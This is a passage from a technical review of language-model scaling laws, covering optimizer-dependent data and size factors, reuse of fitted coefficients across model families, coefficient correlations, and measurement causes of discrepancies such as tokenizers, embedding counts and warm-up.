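| SOAP | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 2.57 ± 0.25 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.75 ± 0.13 |

A data factor of ρ_D multiplies the data term by ρ_D^−β. With AdamW's β of 0.38, Muon's data factor of 2.08 gives 2.08^−0.38 ≈ 0.76, so the data term is 24% smaller than under AdamW. The LLaMA data factor of 1.41 gives 0.88, a 12% reduction. The paper doesn't report the LLaMA family's own coefficients, so the 12% figure uses β from the table above. With a β of 0.27, the reduction for LLaMA would be 9%.

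Here is what Muon's two pairs of factors do to the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, using the AdamW coefficients for both:

| | Size term | Data term | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.193 | 0.072 | |
| Muon with the OLMo-2 factors | 0.197 | 0.054 | −0.0135 |
| Muon with the LLaMA factors | 0.191 | 0.063 | −0.0106 |

The predicted losses differ by only 0.003 nats, about 0.1% of the loss, even though the data factors look far apart. This is partly because the size factors differ in the opposite direction and partly because the data term is already small at 100 tokens per parameter. The small data term also turns small errors in the loss into large errors in ρ_D. If the measured loss of this run were off by 0.01 nats, the ρ_D needed to match it would change by a factor of about 1.6.

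### What the two families share

In both families, the size factor is close to 1, between 0.95 and 1.02, and the data factor is above 1 for all four alternatives to AdamW. Volkova and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimizer mainly affects how much a model learns from its training text.

Every data factor is lower in the LLaMA family than in OLMo-2, by 13% for Scion and by about a third for Muon and SOAP, so the size of the gain does not carry over. The ranking changes only slightly. SOAP is first and Shampoo last in both families, but Muon and Scion swap places. In the LLaMA family, SOAP leads Scion by only 0.02.

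Some of these differences may be noise. If the ± values for the factors are leave-one-out spreads, like those for the separate fits, they understate the uncertainty, because the refits share almost all their runs. The usual correction, the jackknife, multiplies the spread by the square root of one less than the number of runs, a factor of about 5 here. Muon's data factor would then be 2.08 ± 0.42 for OLMo-2 and 1.41 ± 0.38 for LLaMA, and these ranges overlap.

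The factors also determine how much compute an optimizer saves. Because the law depends on N and D only through ρ_N N and ρ_D D, a compute budget C with the new optimizer gives the same loss as a budget ρ_N ρ_D C with AdamW if both train at their own best ratios. For Muon, this product is 2.00 in the OLMo-2 family and 1.44 in the LLaMA family. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured the same quantity on other models and found that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63. Muon saved compute in all three sets of models, but the saving ranged from about a third to a half.

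Muon also lowers the compute-optimal ratio by a factor of roughly ρ_D/ρ_N, which would be about 2.2 for OLMo-2 and 1.4 for LLaMA. A developer who switched to Muon but kept AdamW's best ratio would train on more text than is optimal.

The finding that ρ_N is near 1 holds only when the law uses tokens. Volkova and colleagues also fitted the OLMo-2 runs with running time, in seconds on eight H100 processors, in place of D. Muon's size factor was then 1.22 and its time factor 1.01, so nearly all of its advantage moved to the size term. SOAP's factors were 0.92 and 1.44. Running time grows with model size as well as with the number of tokens, so replacing D with it changes more than the units. The new law fitted the OLMo-2 runs much better, with squared errors 11 to 38 times smaller than in the token version. This gap in fit, which the paper doesn't explain, suggests that two constant factors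 per optimizer miss something in how these models learn from tokens.

Training precision can also change the ranking. *Beyond Outliers*, a related study, trained models with quantized (low-precision) weights and found that the best optimizers in ordinary pretraining may not remain the best. Shampoo, which ranked last in both families here, lost the least accuracy.

### A worse fit and a better forecast

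The shared law is clearly worse than the separate fits on the runs used for fitting. In the OLMo-2 family, its errors are between 2.8 and 3.1 × 10^−4, more than 20 times those of the separate fits. Interpreted as before, that is a typical error of about 1.7% of the loss, roughly as large as the gain from a better optimizer. The errors in the LLaMA family are smaller, between 0.6% and 0.9% of the loss.

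Volkova and colleagues fitted both the shared law and separate laws for each family to runs with fewer than 1 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The shared law had less than half the mean squared error of the separate fits, which means its typical error was at least about 30% smaller. Separate fits are flexible enough to fit the noise in 20 or so runs, and the effect of a small error in an exponent grows with distance from the data.

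This was a short extrapolation. The largest OLMo-2 model in the fit has 766 million parameters, so the target is twice its size and takes four times the compute at the same ratio. Developers often rely on much longer extrapolations. *Puro-2B* (2026) used five model sizes, all trained at 20 tokens per parameter, to estimate this kind of compute saving for a variant of Muon over ordinary Muon. Leaving out one size at a time gave estimates of the saving factor between 1.17 and 1.28. Applying the factor to a larger run assumes that it holds beyond the sizes tested, as the paper acknowledges. Because all the models used the same ratio, the fit also can't separate a size factor from a data factor.

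Some evidence suggests that the advantage doesn't stay constant. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* measures an optimizer's speedup by how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, which is close to the meaning of ρ_D. Volkova and colleagues note that the speedups in that work shrank as models grew. Their law cannot reproduce this when ρ_N is 1 or less, because the speedup it predicts at a given number of tokens then either stays at ρ_D or rises towards it as the model grows.

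### Do optimizers share exponents?

The shared law assumes that changing the optimizer doesn't change α or β, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* fitted a power law in compute to the best runs of three optimizers and found nearly identical exponents, of about 0.05. A better optimizer lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) similarly found that seven optimizers, including Muon, all had a data exponent consistent with one third in a simplified setting where a model learns to imitate a known "teacher".

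In the second result, the exponents agreed only when the learning rate and batch size were tuned for every dataset size. Along a single run, the loss fell at a different rate for each optimizer. Volkova and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each model size but used a batch size of 512 throughout, so their runs at different token counts could show different exponents even if the best achievable exponent is the same.

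Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found the opposite for the size exponent. They tested five optimizer variants on six kinds of data using random-feature regression, a model simple enough to analyze theoretically. Optimizers that rescale the gradient using curvature, as Shampoo and SOAP do, consistently had larger exponents. Ramani and Jain note that whether this happens in large language models is an open question.

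The quadratic theory that Volkova and colleagues offer in support of their law also predicts different exponents for different optimizers. The data exponent is larger by 1 for accelerated gradient descent than for plain gradient descent. They reconcile this with a shared β by assuming that the measured loss is an unknown power function of the theoretical loss, with a different power for each optimizer. This assumption makes the theory compatible with the shared law but is not evidence for it.

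### What the experiment leaves open about transfer

The two families differ in architecture, training text and model shapes, and were tuned separately, so the experiment can't show which of these caused a difference in results, such as Muon's data factors of 2.08 and 1.41. The design is reasonable for showing that a pattern holds when all of these change at once, and the pattern of ρ_N near 1 and ρ_D above 1 did hold.

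Volkova and colleagues fitted five new coefficients to the LLaMA-style AdamW runs instead of applying the OLMo-2 curve to them. They tested transfer only from AdamW to other optimizers within a family. The paper gives no numerical evidence for the claim, in its list of contributions, that "architecture choice can be viewed as rescaling the number of parameters N", which would mean that one size factor turns the OLMo-2 curve into the LLaMA curve. Each ρ_N compares an optimizer with AdamW in the same family, and no factor compares the two families. Such a factor couldn't be estimated from these runs either, because the families were also trained on different text, which can change E, B and β.

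The reference curves are also weakly determined. The four token-to-parameter ratios fail the ratio test in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, with an estimated condition number of 380. Computed exactly, with the seven OLMo-2 sizes and AdamW's fitted exponents, the condition number is about 64, under the limit of 100. But this lower value depends on the gap of 0.11 between α and β, which the same runs determined poorly. If both exponents were 0.38, the condition number would again be about 380. Taken literally, the AdamW coefficients put the compute-optimal ratio for a 1-billion-parameter model at about 4 tokens per parameter, far below the lowest ratio in the experiment.

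Training both architectures on both datasets would test transfer directly. Two of the four combinations already exist. The other two, OLMo-2-style models on FineWeb and LLaMA-style models on ClimbMix, would take 52 AdamW runs at the same sizes and ratios, or about 1.4 × 10^22 operations. Adding runs at 20 and 400 tokens per parameter to all four combinations would widen the range of ratios and bring the total to 104 new runs and 4.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly two thirds of the compute in the original experiment.

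All four combinations would need the same vocabulary and test text for their losses to be comparable. The two architectures should also scale width and depth by the same rule. The five-text experiment by Kricheli and colleagues covers part of this, but only for small models of one architecture.

The researchers would then fit the law to the OLMo-2 runs on one text and use it to predict LLaMA runs on the same text, in four ways:

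- with all five coefficients unchanged
- with one fitted size factor, which tests the remark about rescaling N
- with α, β and E unchanged but A and B refitted
- with all five coefficients refitted on smaller LLaMA models, as a baseline

The comparison should use LLaMA models larger than any in the fits and at least one token-to-parameter ratio that the fits leave out. A few repeated runs with new random seeds would show how much error is unavoidable. If the single size factor predicted the large models about as well as the full refit, a developer could move a curve between architectures with a few small runs. Repeating the comparison across texts, with the architecture fixed, would show how much of the curve depends on the data. Muon runs in all four combinations of architecture and text would show whether its data factor depends on the architecture or the text.

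## Borrowing fitted coefficients from other model families

Volkova and colleagues fitted a new curve for their LLaMA-style models. A developer who can't afford a full grid of runs might instead reuse coefficients that someone fitted on another family and estimate only the rest. There are three ways to do this, and they assume different things:

| Borrowed | Estimated in the new family | Smallest experiment | What has to be true |
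|---|---|---|---|
| All five coefficients | Nothing | None | Both families have the same loss at the same N and D |
| α and β | E, A and B | Three runs, with two sizes and two token counts | Both terms shrink at the same rate in both families |
| A and α | E, B and β | Checkpoints of one model | A larger model gains the same number of nats in both families |

### The whole curve

Borrowing the whole curve is the strongest form of transfer and the most likely to fail. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) fitted the additive law to 54 of the Chinchilla runs and got E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353. For the smaller Olmo 3, with 7 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion training tokens, these coefficients predict a loss of 1.87 + 0.17 + 0.05 = 2.09 nats, but the measured loss was 2.17.

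The law that Merrill and colleagues fitted to their own small models predicted a loss of 2.16, which makes the borrowed law's error of under 4% less impressive. That error, 0.08 nats, is also about 15% of the reducible loss in their fit. Some of the agreement is luck, since the two groups measured loss on different text with different vocabularies.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends pilot runs within the model family, because a change in optimization or training text can change the curve. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to predict the change. It fits a base law on one source text, along with a few coefficients for how the law shifts when the text is altered, and reuses them for other texts. The coefficient that shifts the loss floor depends on the source text, so a very different target text may still need its own calibration runs.

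### The exponents

If α and β are known, the additive law is linear in E, A and B. Ordinary least squares then finds their best-fitting values exactly, without a search that could get stuck in a local minimum. Fixing the exponents also removes the trade-off between each exponent and its coefficient. If the borrowed exponents are equal or nearly equal, the runs still need to cover more than one token-to-parameter ratio.

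*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) takes prior distributions for α and β from Hoffmann and colleagues, rather than fixed values, for its models trained on molecules. The estimates could therefore shift away from the priors to fit the paper's own runs.

A wrong exponent has little effect on predictions near the fitted data, but in the earlier example an error of 0.05 in α became noticeable at 100 billion parameters. Published values of α differ by more than that. The Olmo 3 fit has an α of 0.25, while *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports 0.408, fitted to 73 training runs without distillation.

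Borrowed coefficients also depend on the assumptions behind the original fit. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, set α equal to β in advance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested that restriction by fitting scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and predicting larger ones. The restriction slightly improved predictions for the largest model (268 million parameters) but worsened them for models of 67 million to 134 million.

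### The size term

The least compute-intensive useful form of transfer borrows only A and α and requires a single small model from the new family. This model has size N₁, and the target model has size N₂.

The small model's size never changes during training, so its checkpoints follow a curve in D alone:

L(N₁, D) = F₁ + B/D^β, where F₁ = E + A/N₁^α

Fitting this curve gives F₁, B and β. The checkpoints can't show how much of F₁ is E and how much is the size term, and the borrowed coefficients make the split: E = F₁ − A/N₁^α. Putting everything back into the additive law gives the prediction for the target:

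L(N₂, D₂) = F₁ + B/D₂^β + A(N₂^(−α) − N₁^(−α))

The borrowed fit enters only through the last term, which is the step in loss between the two sizes. An error in its E has no effect, because the method never uses E. If its size term is too high by the same amount at N₁ and N₂, the error cancels. If the small model trained on as many tokens as the target will, the developer can add the step to the small model's final loss without fitting a curve.

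Here is the step from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters according to five published fits:

| Fit | A | α | Size term, 1 billion | Size term, 7 billion | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 521 | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.174 | −0.172 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 406 | 0.339 | 0.360 | 0.186 | −0.174 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 482 | 0.348 | 0.357 | 0.182 | −0.176 |
| Volkova and colleagues, AdamW | 4,966 | 0.49 | 0.193 | 0.074 | −0.119 |
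| *Distillation Scaling Laws* | 3,355 | 0.408 | 0.714 | 0.323 | −0.391 |

The first three give steps that agree to within 0.004 nats, even though the floor E differs by 0.18 nats among them. But all three come from the same Chinchilla runs, so their agreement shows that the step is well determined for those runs, not that it is the same in other families. The last two give steps of −0.12 and −0.39. For a target with a loss of about 2.2 nats, choosing one over the other would change the forecast by 12%.

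The Olmo 3 losses allow a rough check on a longer step, from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The coefficients of Muennighoff and colleagues predict a drop of 0.07 nats, and the family's own law predicts 0.11. The measured loss fell by 0.15, from 2.17 to 2.02. A difference in training tokens could explain part of the measured drop, but the drop predicted by the borrowed coefficients was probably too small.

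The method also assumes that the additive law is right, since it uses the same step at every token count. Under the coupled law that Videau and colleagues fitted to SK-Grid, going from 0.2 billion to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.21 nats at 2 billion tokens and by 0.55 nats at 200 billion. Under that law, a developer who takes the step from models trained on little text would underestimate the gain for models trained on a lot.

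### Tests on published families

Choshen and colleagues tested this method on published models. They collected losses for 485 models in more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT, OLMo, Bloom, GPT-3, Gopher, and some mixture-of-experts and non-transformer models. They read some of these losses off published figures. The data cover 1.9 million training steps, and the researchers used them to fit over 1,000 scaling laws.

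The borrowing test fixed A and α at the values from Muennighoff and colleagues, fitted the other three coefficients to the checkpoints of one smaller model, and predicted the largest model in the family. For OLMo, fitting to the 1-billion-parameter model's checkpoints predicted the 7-billion-parameter model with an error below 1%.

That is a good result for one small model. Reusing the small model's loss as the prediction would have missed by roughly 8% if the true improvement was near 0.17 nats. Same-family fits, such as the trajectory law in *Universal scaling law*, are only slightly more accurate and need several larger runs.

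The results for OPT were much worse. Predictions of the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37%, 25% and 15% when they started from models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. (The first figure is probably a slip for 6.7 billion, since the list of OPT sizes in *μ-MoE* (2025) has no 8.7-billion-parameter model.)

A slightly wrong exponent can't explain errors this large. If the target's loss is about 2 nats, a 37% error is about 0.7 nats, four times the size term that the borrowed coefficients give for a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The errors do shrink in nearly the same proportion as the three borrowed steps, which are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05 nats. That would happen if OPT's true A were a fixed multiple of the borrowed one, but the multiple would have to be about seven, far more than in any of the fits above. The fitted data terms may also have been poor. Choshen and colleagues had trouble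 with OPT's early checkpoints in their other tests. They also report absolute errors, so we can't tell whether the predictions were too high or too low.

They found that a constant size term was adequate for most families, though errors were larger than in the source family and grew with the size of the target. The exception was T5-Pile, an encoder–decoder model, where one network reads the input and another writes the output. MIT EECS's article about the work, *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, recommends borrowing from a family with a similar architecture, and only when the budget is very tight.

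*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to benchmark scores. Its model shares some parameters across families and benchmarks, so data from every family help to estimate them. Choshen and colleagues consider *Sloth* a more efficient way of predicting from one model and suggest combining the two methods.

### How much of the error is noise

Choshen and colleagues put the lowest error to expect from a scaling-law forecast at about 4%. The OLMo forecast's error is below that limit, so its accuracy is partly luck. The OPT errors are four to nine times the limit.

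That limit rests partly on the 3.5% variation between restarts, a figure that comes from MultiBERTs. As van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, describe it, that is a set of 25 BERT models of one size trained with different seeds. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, so its variation may be a poor guide to models that predict the next token. Measurements on such models are much lower:

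- *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats across seeds for a model with 50 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of the loss.
- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found 0.008 nats for 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens.
- *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained a 111-million-parameter model five times at each setting and saw little variation, except at the highest constant learning rates, where the loss sometimes spiked and did not fully recover.

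Occasional bad runs matter more than this ordinary noise. Van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 Pythia runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two runs at the largest size, both of which had loss spikes.

So an error of 1% is probably several times the ordinary noise, and the OLMo forecast did not depend on unusually lucky seeds. But 4% is too loose a limit for testing a borrowed step. On a loss of 2.2 nats, 4% is 0.09 nats, about half of the step from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, so a borrowed step half as large as the true one would pass.

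Bad runs are a particular danger when a forecast rests on one small model, because any error in that model's loss passes straight into the forecast. If bad tuning makes the loss 0.05 nats too high, the forecast is also 0.05 nats too high. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are the hardest to tune. In a random search over training settings, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could not recover a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 configurations per size, and needed 256 for an accurate one.

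A model that spoils a fit is also hard to spot. Choshen and colleagues tried to find such models with cross-validation, but it didn't identify them. In 58% of cases, leaving out the hardest-to-predict model gave the worst possible forecast of the real target. They recommend using about five models of different sizes where the budget allows.

### Coefficients that lie on lines

The borrowing test worked for most families, even though all five coefficients often differed dramatically between families when Choshen and colleagues fitted each family separately. But A and α were nearly linearly related across families, and so were B and β. (Choshen and colleagues write the size term as e^A/N^α, so their A is the logarithm of the A used here.) Three principal components, which are weighted combinations of the coefficients, explained 99.49% of the variance in the five coefficients.

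They suggest that the law may have fewer real degrees of freedom than its five coefficients imply. The algebra supports this if the lines are real. Suppose that every family satisfies ln A = ln c + α ln N\*, with the same c and N\*. Then

A/N^α = c × (N\*/N)^α

and every family has the same size term, c, at the same model size N\*. The exponent alone determines the rest of the size term. If the data term behaves in the same way, only α, β and E remain, which matches the three components.

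However, the trade-off between a coefficient and its exponent in any fit over a limited range of sizes also puts A and α on a line. Noise in the losses moves each fit along its own trade-off line, so fits with similar size ranges and similar losses will spread out along roughly the same line, even if every family has the same true α. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports the same strong correlations in a power law with a floor, for models unrelated to text.

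The 99.49% figure does little to decide between these readings. If the analysis used the coefficients in their raw units, three components would explain nearly all the variance anyway, because ln A, ln B and E vary far more than the exponents do. In Volkova and colleagues' five separate fits, α and β together account for less than 0.3% of the total variance, so three components would explain over 99.7% of it even if the exponents were unrelated to the other coefficients.

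The families that don't fit the pattern don't settle which reading is right either. T5-Pile is again an exception, and four other families, all trained on several passes over the same text, have a different relationship between B and β. Repeating text changes how much a model learns from each token, which would shift the line under either reading.

### What the slope can show

Chemists have argued over the same problem for decades. For each of several similar reactions, they measure how the equilibrium changes with temperature and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the enthalpy and whose intercept gives the entropy. When they plot the enthalpies against the entropies, the points often fall on a line, which some chemists take as a physical law and others as an artifact of the fitting.

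Griessen and Dam (2021), in *Simple Accurate Verification of Enthalpy‐Entropy Compensation and Isoequilibrium Relationship*, simulated 500,000 sets of eight reactions with random data. In 92% of the sets, a linear fit of enthalpy against entropy had an R² above 0.97, so a good linear fit is not evidence of a law. The slope is more useful because it equals the temperature at which the reactions' lines come closest to crossing. In more than 98% of the random sets, that temperature was inside the measured range, often near its middle, so a crossing well outside the range is unlikely to be an artifact.

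The size term has the same form, since ln(A/N^α) = ln A − α ln N. The slope of ln A against α is ln N\*, where N\* is the model size at which the families' size terms would be equal. If the additive law had no floor and the relationship between ln A and α were an artifact of fitting, N\* would be near the middle of the fitted sizes.

The floor changes the answer. If α rises by a small amount δ and ln A rises by sδ, the size term changes by (s − ln N) × δ × A/N^α. E can cancel this change only where it is nearly the same for all sizes, and it is flattest where ln N = s + 1/α. A fit centered on a model size N₀ therefore moves along a line with slope

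s = ln N₀ − 1/α

With α = 0.35, this slope puts the crossing at about 1/17 the size of the typical model in the fit. The trade-off alone would therefore produce a crossing below the smallest model, and anyone applying the chemists' test without this correction would mistake it for a real law.

In Volkova and colleagues' five fits, for example, the slope of ln A against α is 16.4, with an R² of 0.99. This means the fitted curves cross at about 13 million parameters, below their smallest models, which have about 50 million. The formula predicts a slope of about 17 for their range of sizes, so the trade-off between A and α can explain the line even if α doesn't really differ between the optimizers.

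The line's height is more informative than its slope. At α = 0.353, the line through those five fits gives A ≈ 550, close to the 521 that Muennighoff and colleagues found on Chinchilla runs. At α = 0.408, it gives about 1,350, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* reports 3,355, so that family's size term is about 2.5 times what the line implies. Families close to the line have similar size terms at ordinary model sizes, which borrowing requires. A and α should therefore always come from the same fit. Combining the A of 3,355 with an α of 0.353 would give a 1-billion-parameter model a size term of 2.2 nats.

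Choshen and colleagues released their data, so the slope test could be applied to all the families. Refitting each family many times on resampled runs would show the direction of the trade-off between its coefficients. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) used 1,500 resamples in this way to find correlations among the coefficients of a single law. If the line across families runs parallel to the lines within them, the trade-off explains the line across families. A different slope, or one line that fits families with very different size ranges equally well, would point to a real law.

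The tightness of the crossing is another check. Only 0.1% of Griessen and Dam's random sets had a spread at the narrowest point that was less than a tenth of the largest spread in the measured range.

The two readings differ most in what they imply for large models. If the lines really cross at a small model size, a family with a larger α has a lower size term at every practical size, and its relative advantage grows with scale. If the lines are an artifact, a larger fitted α is weak evidence of which family will do better. Tying A to α and B to β would make the law easier to fit in either case, but only testing its forecasts on models much larger than those in the fit could show whether the ties are real.

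## Why fitted curves differ between families

Some differences between two families' fitted curves come from the models and their training text, while others come only from how each group measured its runs. A developer can remove most of the measurement differences with arithmetic before training anything.

### Loss per token and loss per character

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines how much text each token covers. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions per page, but each one is harder, so the loss per token is higher even if the model is equally good. Measuring the loss in bits per character removes this effect:

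bits per character = (loss per token in nats / ln 2) × (tokens / characters)

Both counts must come from the same test text. In the Farseer study, Li and colleagues report all their losses in this unit and note that loss per token is enough only for comparisons within one family. The unit probably explains much of why additive fits to their grid give an irreducible loss near 0.45, while fits in nats per token usually give 1.6 to 2.2.

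Here is an example for two families, with assumed figures:

| | Family P | Family Q |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per token | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Loss in nats per token | 2.30 | 2.10 |
| Loss in bits per token | 3.32 | 3.03 |
| Loss in bits per character | 0.737 | 0.757 |

Family Q seems better by 0.20 nats per token, but it needs 2.7% more bits for the same text.

The same arithmetic converts a whole curve. Suppose a model learns equally well from the same text with either tokenizer, and let r be Q's characters per token divided by P's, or 0.889. An additive law fitted in P's tokens then has these coefficients in Q's:

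E′ = rE, A′ = rA, B′ = r^(1−β) × B

The exponents stay the same. With the re-fitted Chinchilla values, E falls from 1.817 to 1.615, A from 482 to 428 and B from 2,085 to 1,935. B changes proportionally less than A because the same text now contains more tokens, which partly offsets the lower loss per token. The 0.20-nat drop in E alone is larger than the gain from making a model seven times larger in the earlier example. The best token-to-parameter ratio rises by 12.5%, only because the same text has 12.5% more tokens.

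This conversion is approximate because a tokenizer can also affect how well a model learns, and its vocabulary size changes the number of embedding parameters.

### Leaving out the embeddings

The best-known disagreement between two scaling laws also came largely from measurement. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. In the additive law this exponent is β/(α + β), so underestimating α or overestimating β leads to models that are too large at big compute budgets.

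Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to the embeddings, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of N and Hoffmann and colleagues included. If a family keeps its width proportional to its depth, the other parameters grow as the cube of the width, while the embeddings grow only in proportion to it. The total is therefore

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

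where N excludes the embeddings. For the Chinchilla models, ω is about 47,500. With that value, embeddings are half of all parameters when N is about 10 million, 18% when it is 100 million and under 5% when it is 1 billion.

In a very small model, doubling the width multiplies N by eight but the total parameter count by only a little more than two. Plotted against N, the loss therefore seems to improve too slowly, and the fitted α comes out too low. As models get smaller, the fitted α approaches a third of its true value.

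Pearce and Song first tested this without training any models. They used the re-fitted Chinchilla law to generate loss curves for 20 models ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, roughly the range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. Measured in non-embedding parameters, the best size grew as C^0.78, or as C^0.74 with the 2022 coefficients. They then trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 excluding embeddings. When they changed the learning-rate scheme, the exponent for all parameters stayed between 0.46 and 0.58.

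### Last-layer compute, warm-up and tuning

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reproduced the Kaplan result with new training runs and then corrected its faults one by one. The study used over 900 runs. These are the results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

| Setup | Exponent of the best model size | Best ratio across the budgets | α/β implied by the exponent |
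|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's settings | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 | 0.20 |
| With the last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 9 to 232 | 0.42 |
| With a shorter warm-up as well | 0.602 | 7 to 50 | 0.66 |
| With cosine decay as well | 0.571 | 10 to 39 | 0.75 |
| Settings tuned by model size, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 | 1.01 |

The last layer of a transformer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute estimate along with the embeddings, but it uses compute on every token processed. Omitting this layer understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

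The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its peak, lasted for the first 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size. With a small budget, the best run ended before or soon after that point. Small models had to train on more text than would otherwise be best to get past the warm-up. The researchers replaced it with a warm-up lasting one token per parameter.

The batch size was another problem. Each step used about 524,000 tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. For each model size, the researchers separately chose the batch size, the learning rate, and the setting that controls how long AdamW averages over past squared gradients.

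Errors in counting, such as omitting the last layer, mainly lower α. The long warm-up and large batches raise the loss of runs with few tokens, so they probably raise β instead. Either way, the fitted law gives larger optimal models as budgets grow.

Adding learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected as the cause of the difference, hardly changed the exponent, and the last row of the table matches their result without decay. The last layer accounts for 38% of the total drop in the exponent, and the warm-up and the tuning account for 31% each. On a second text collection, OpenWebText2, the exponent fell in a similar sequence, from 0.864 to 0.518.

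Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to parameter counting, but they started from a smaller gap. They tried to reproduce 0.73, which Kaplan and colleagues obtained after adjusting for batch size, rather than the unadjusted 0.88. Their simulation gave 0.78, which is already above 0.73 and so leaves nothing for the warm-up effect found in the larger experiment to explain. Parameter counting is probably the largest single cause, but not the only one.

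All three faults matter most for small models, so they most distort a fit to a ladder of small models. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets and hardly at all at the largest.

### Errors that move the best ratio

Schaeffer and colleagues altered the Chinchilla parameter counts in three ways. Adding or subtracting a constant made the best token-to-parameter ratio drift with compute. Stretching the range of sizes by a power s, so that large models looked larger and small ones smaller, changed α to α/s and made the best ratio fall with compute when s was well above 1. Adding random errors to the counts made every coefficient less certain and raised the estimated best ratio.

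Schaeffer and colleagues express the corrections from two studies of the Kaplan–Chinchilla gap as changes in the size exponent α, so they can compare them with their own results. Including the embeddings raised α from 0.135 to 0.366 in Pearce and Song's work, and including the last layer raised it from 0.072 to 0.152 in the other study. Two groups could therefore train identical models and publish values of α that differ by more than a factor of two.

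Researchers disagree about whether to count embedding parameters. Pearce and Song advise counting all parameters. Li and colleagues fitted the Farseer grid both with and without embeddings, which make up 40% of the smallest model's parameters and 6% of the largest's. Both versions fitted the grid well. When extrapolated to a model with 25.1 billion parameters, the version with embeddings had an error of 0.029, more than four times that of the version without. This test used only one large model and one type of law, so it does not settle the question.

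*Resolving Discrepancies* offers a compromise that counts the last layer but not the input embeddings. Looking up input embeddings takes almost no compute, while the last layer requires a matrix multiplication for every token. When comparing families, using the same rule for both matters more than which rule it is. Some families also share one table between input and output while others have two, so under a rule that counts both input and output tables, otherwise identical models can differ in size by a whole table.

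### Architecture down to the model's shape

Li and colleagues define a model family more strictly than most studies do. A family's rules must determine every detail of the model from the parameter budget N alone: attention type, normalization placement, activation function, attention head size, use of experts, the ratio of width to depth, and the ratio of feed-forward width to model width. They assume that each such family has its own scaling law for each training text.

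This is more a working assumption than a finding, since they trained only LLaMA-style models. They did test the two shape ratios, holding either the parameter count or the compute roughly constant. The loss had a broad, flat minimum for both ratios, so a moderately different shape raises the loss only slightly. They care more that the shape stays the same as models grow. In the Farseer grid, the width divided by the number of layers stays between 61 and 71 for all 21 model sizes.

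The fitted exponent α can change if model shape varies across a ladder. If the smallest models are unusually shallow and perform somewhat worse because of it, loss falls faster with size than it would at a constant shape, and the fitted α is too high. This could have affected the OLMo-2-style ladder in the optimizer experiment, but no one has measured how much.

### Predicting one loss from another

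Training text changes the irreducible loss because some text is easier to predict than other text. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a rule that converts losses on one training text into losses on another. Using the OLMo code and a single tokenizer, they trained 88 models on each of six collections, 528 in all, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They paired models of the same size and number of tokens but different training text, and found that the two losses L₀ and L₁ followed

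L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

The fit relates the losses L₀ and L₁ of two models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of different text, by L₁ = E₁ + K(L₀ − E₀)^κ, where E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses on the two texts and K and κ are fitted. From FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, to the code collection StarCoder, K is 0.63 and κ is 1.10. The irreducible loss is 1.97 on FineWeb-Edu and 0.85 on StarCoder. A model with a loss of 2.37 on FineWeb-Edu has 0.40 nats of reducible loss, so a model of the same size trained on the same amount of code should have a loss of 0.85 + 0.63 × 0.40^1.10, or about 1.08.

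Across all pairs of collections, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. The fits extrapolated well to one 3.3-billion-parameter model per collection, trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting.

The additive law does not keep its form under this conversion unless κ is 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore used the Kaplan formula with an irreducible loss added:

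L = E + [(A/N)^(α/β) + B/D]^β

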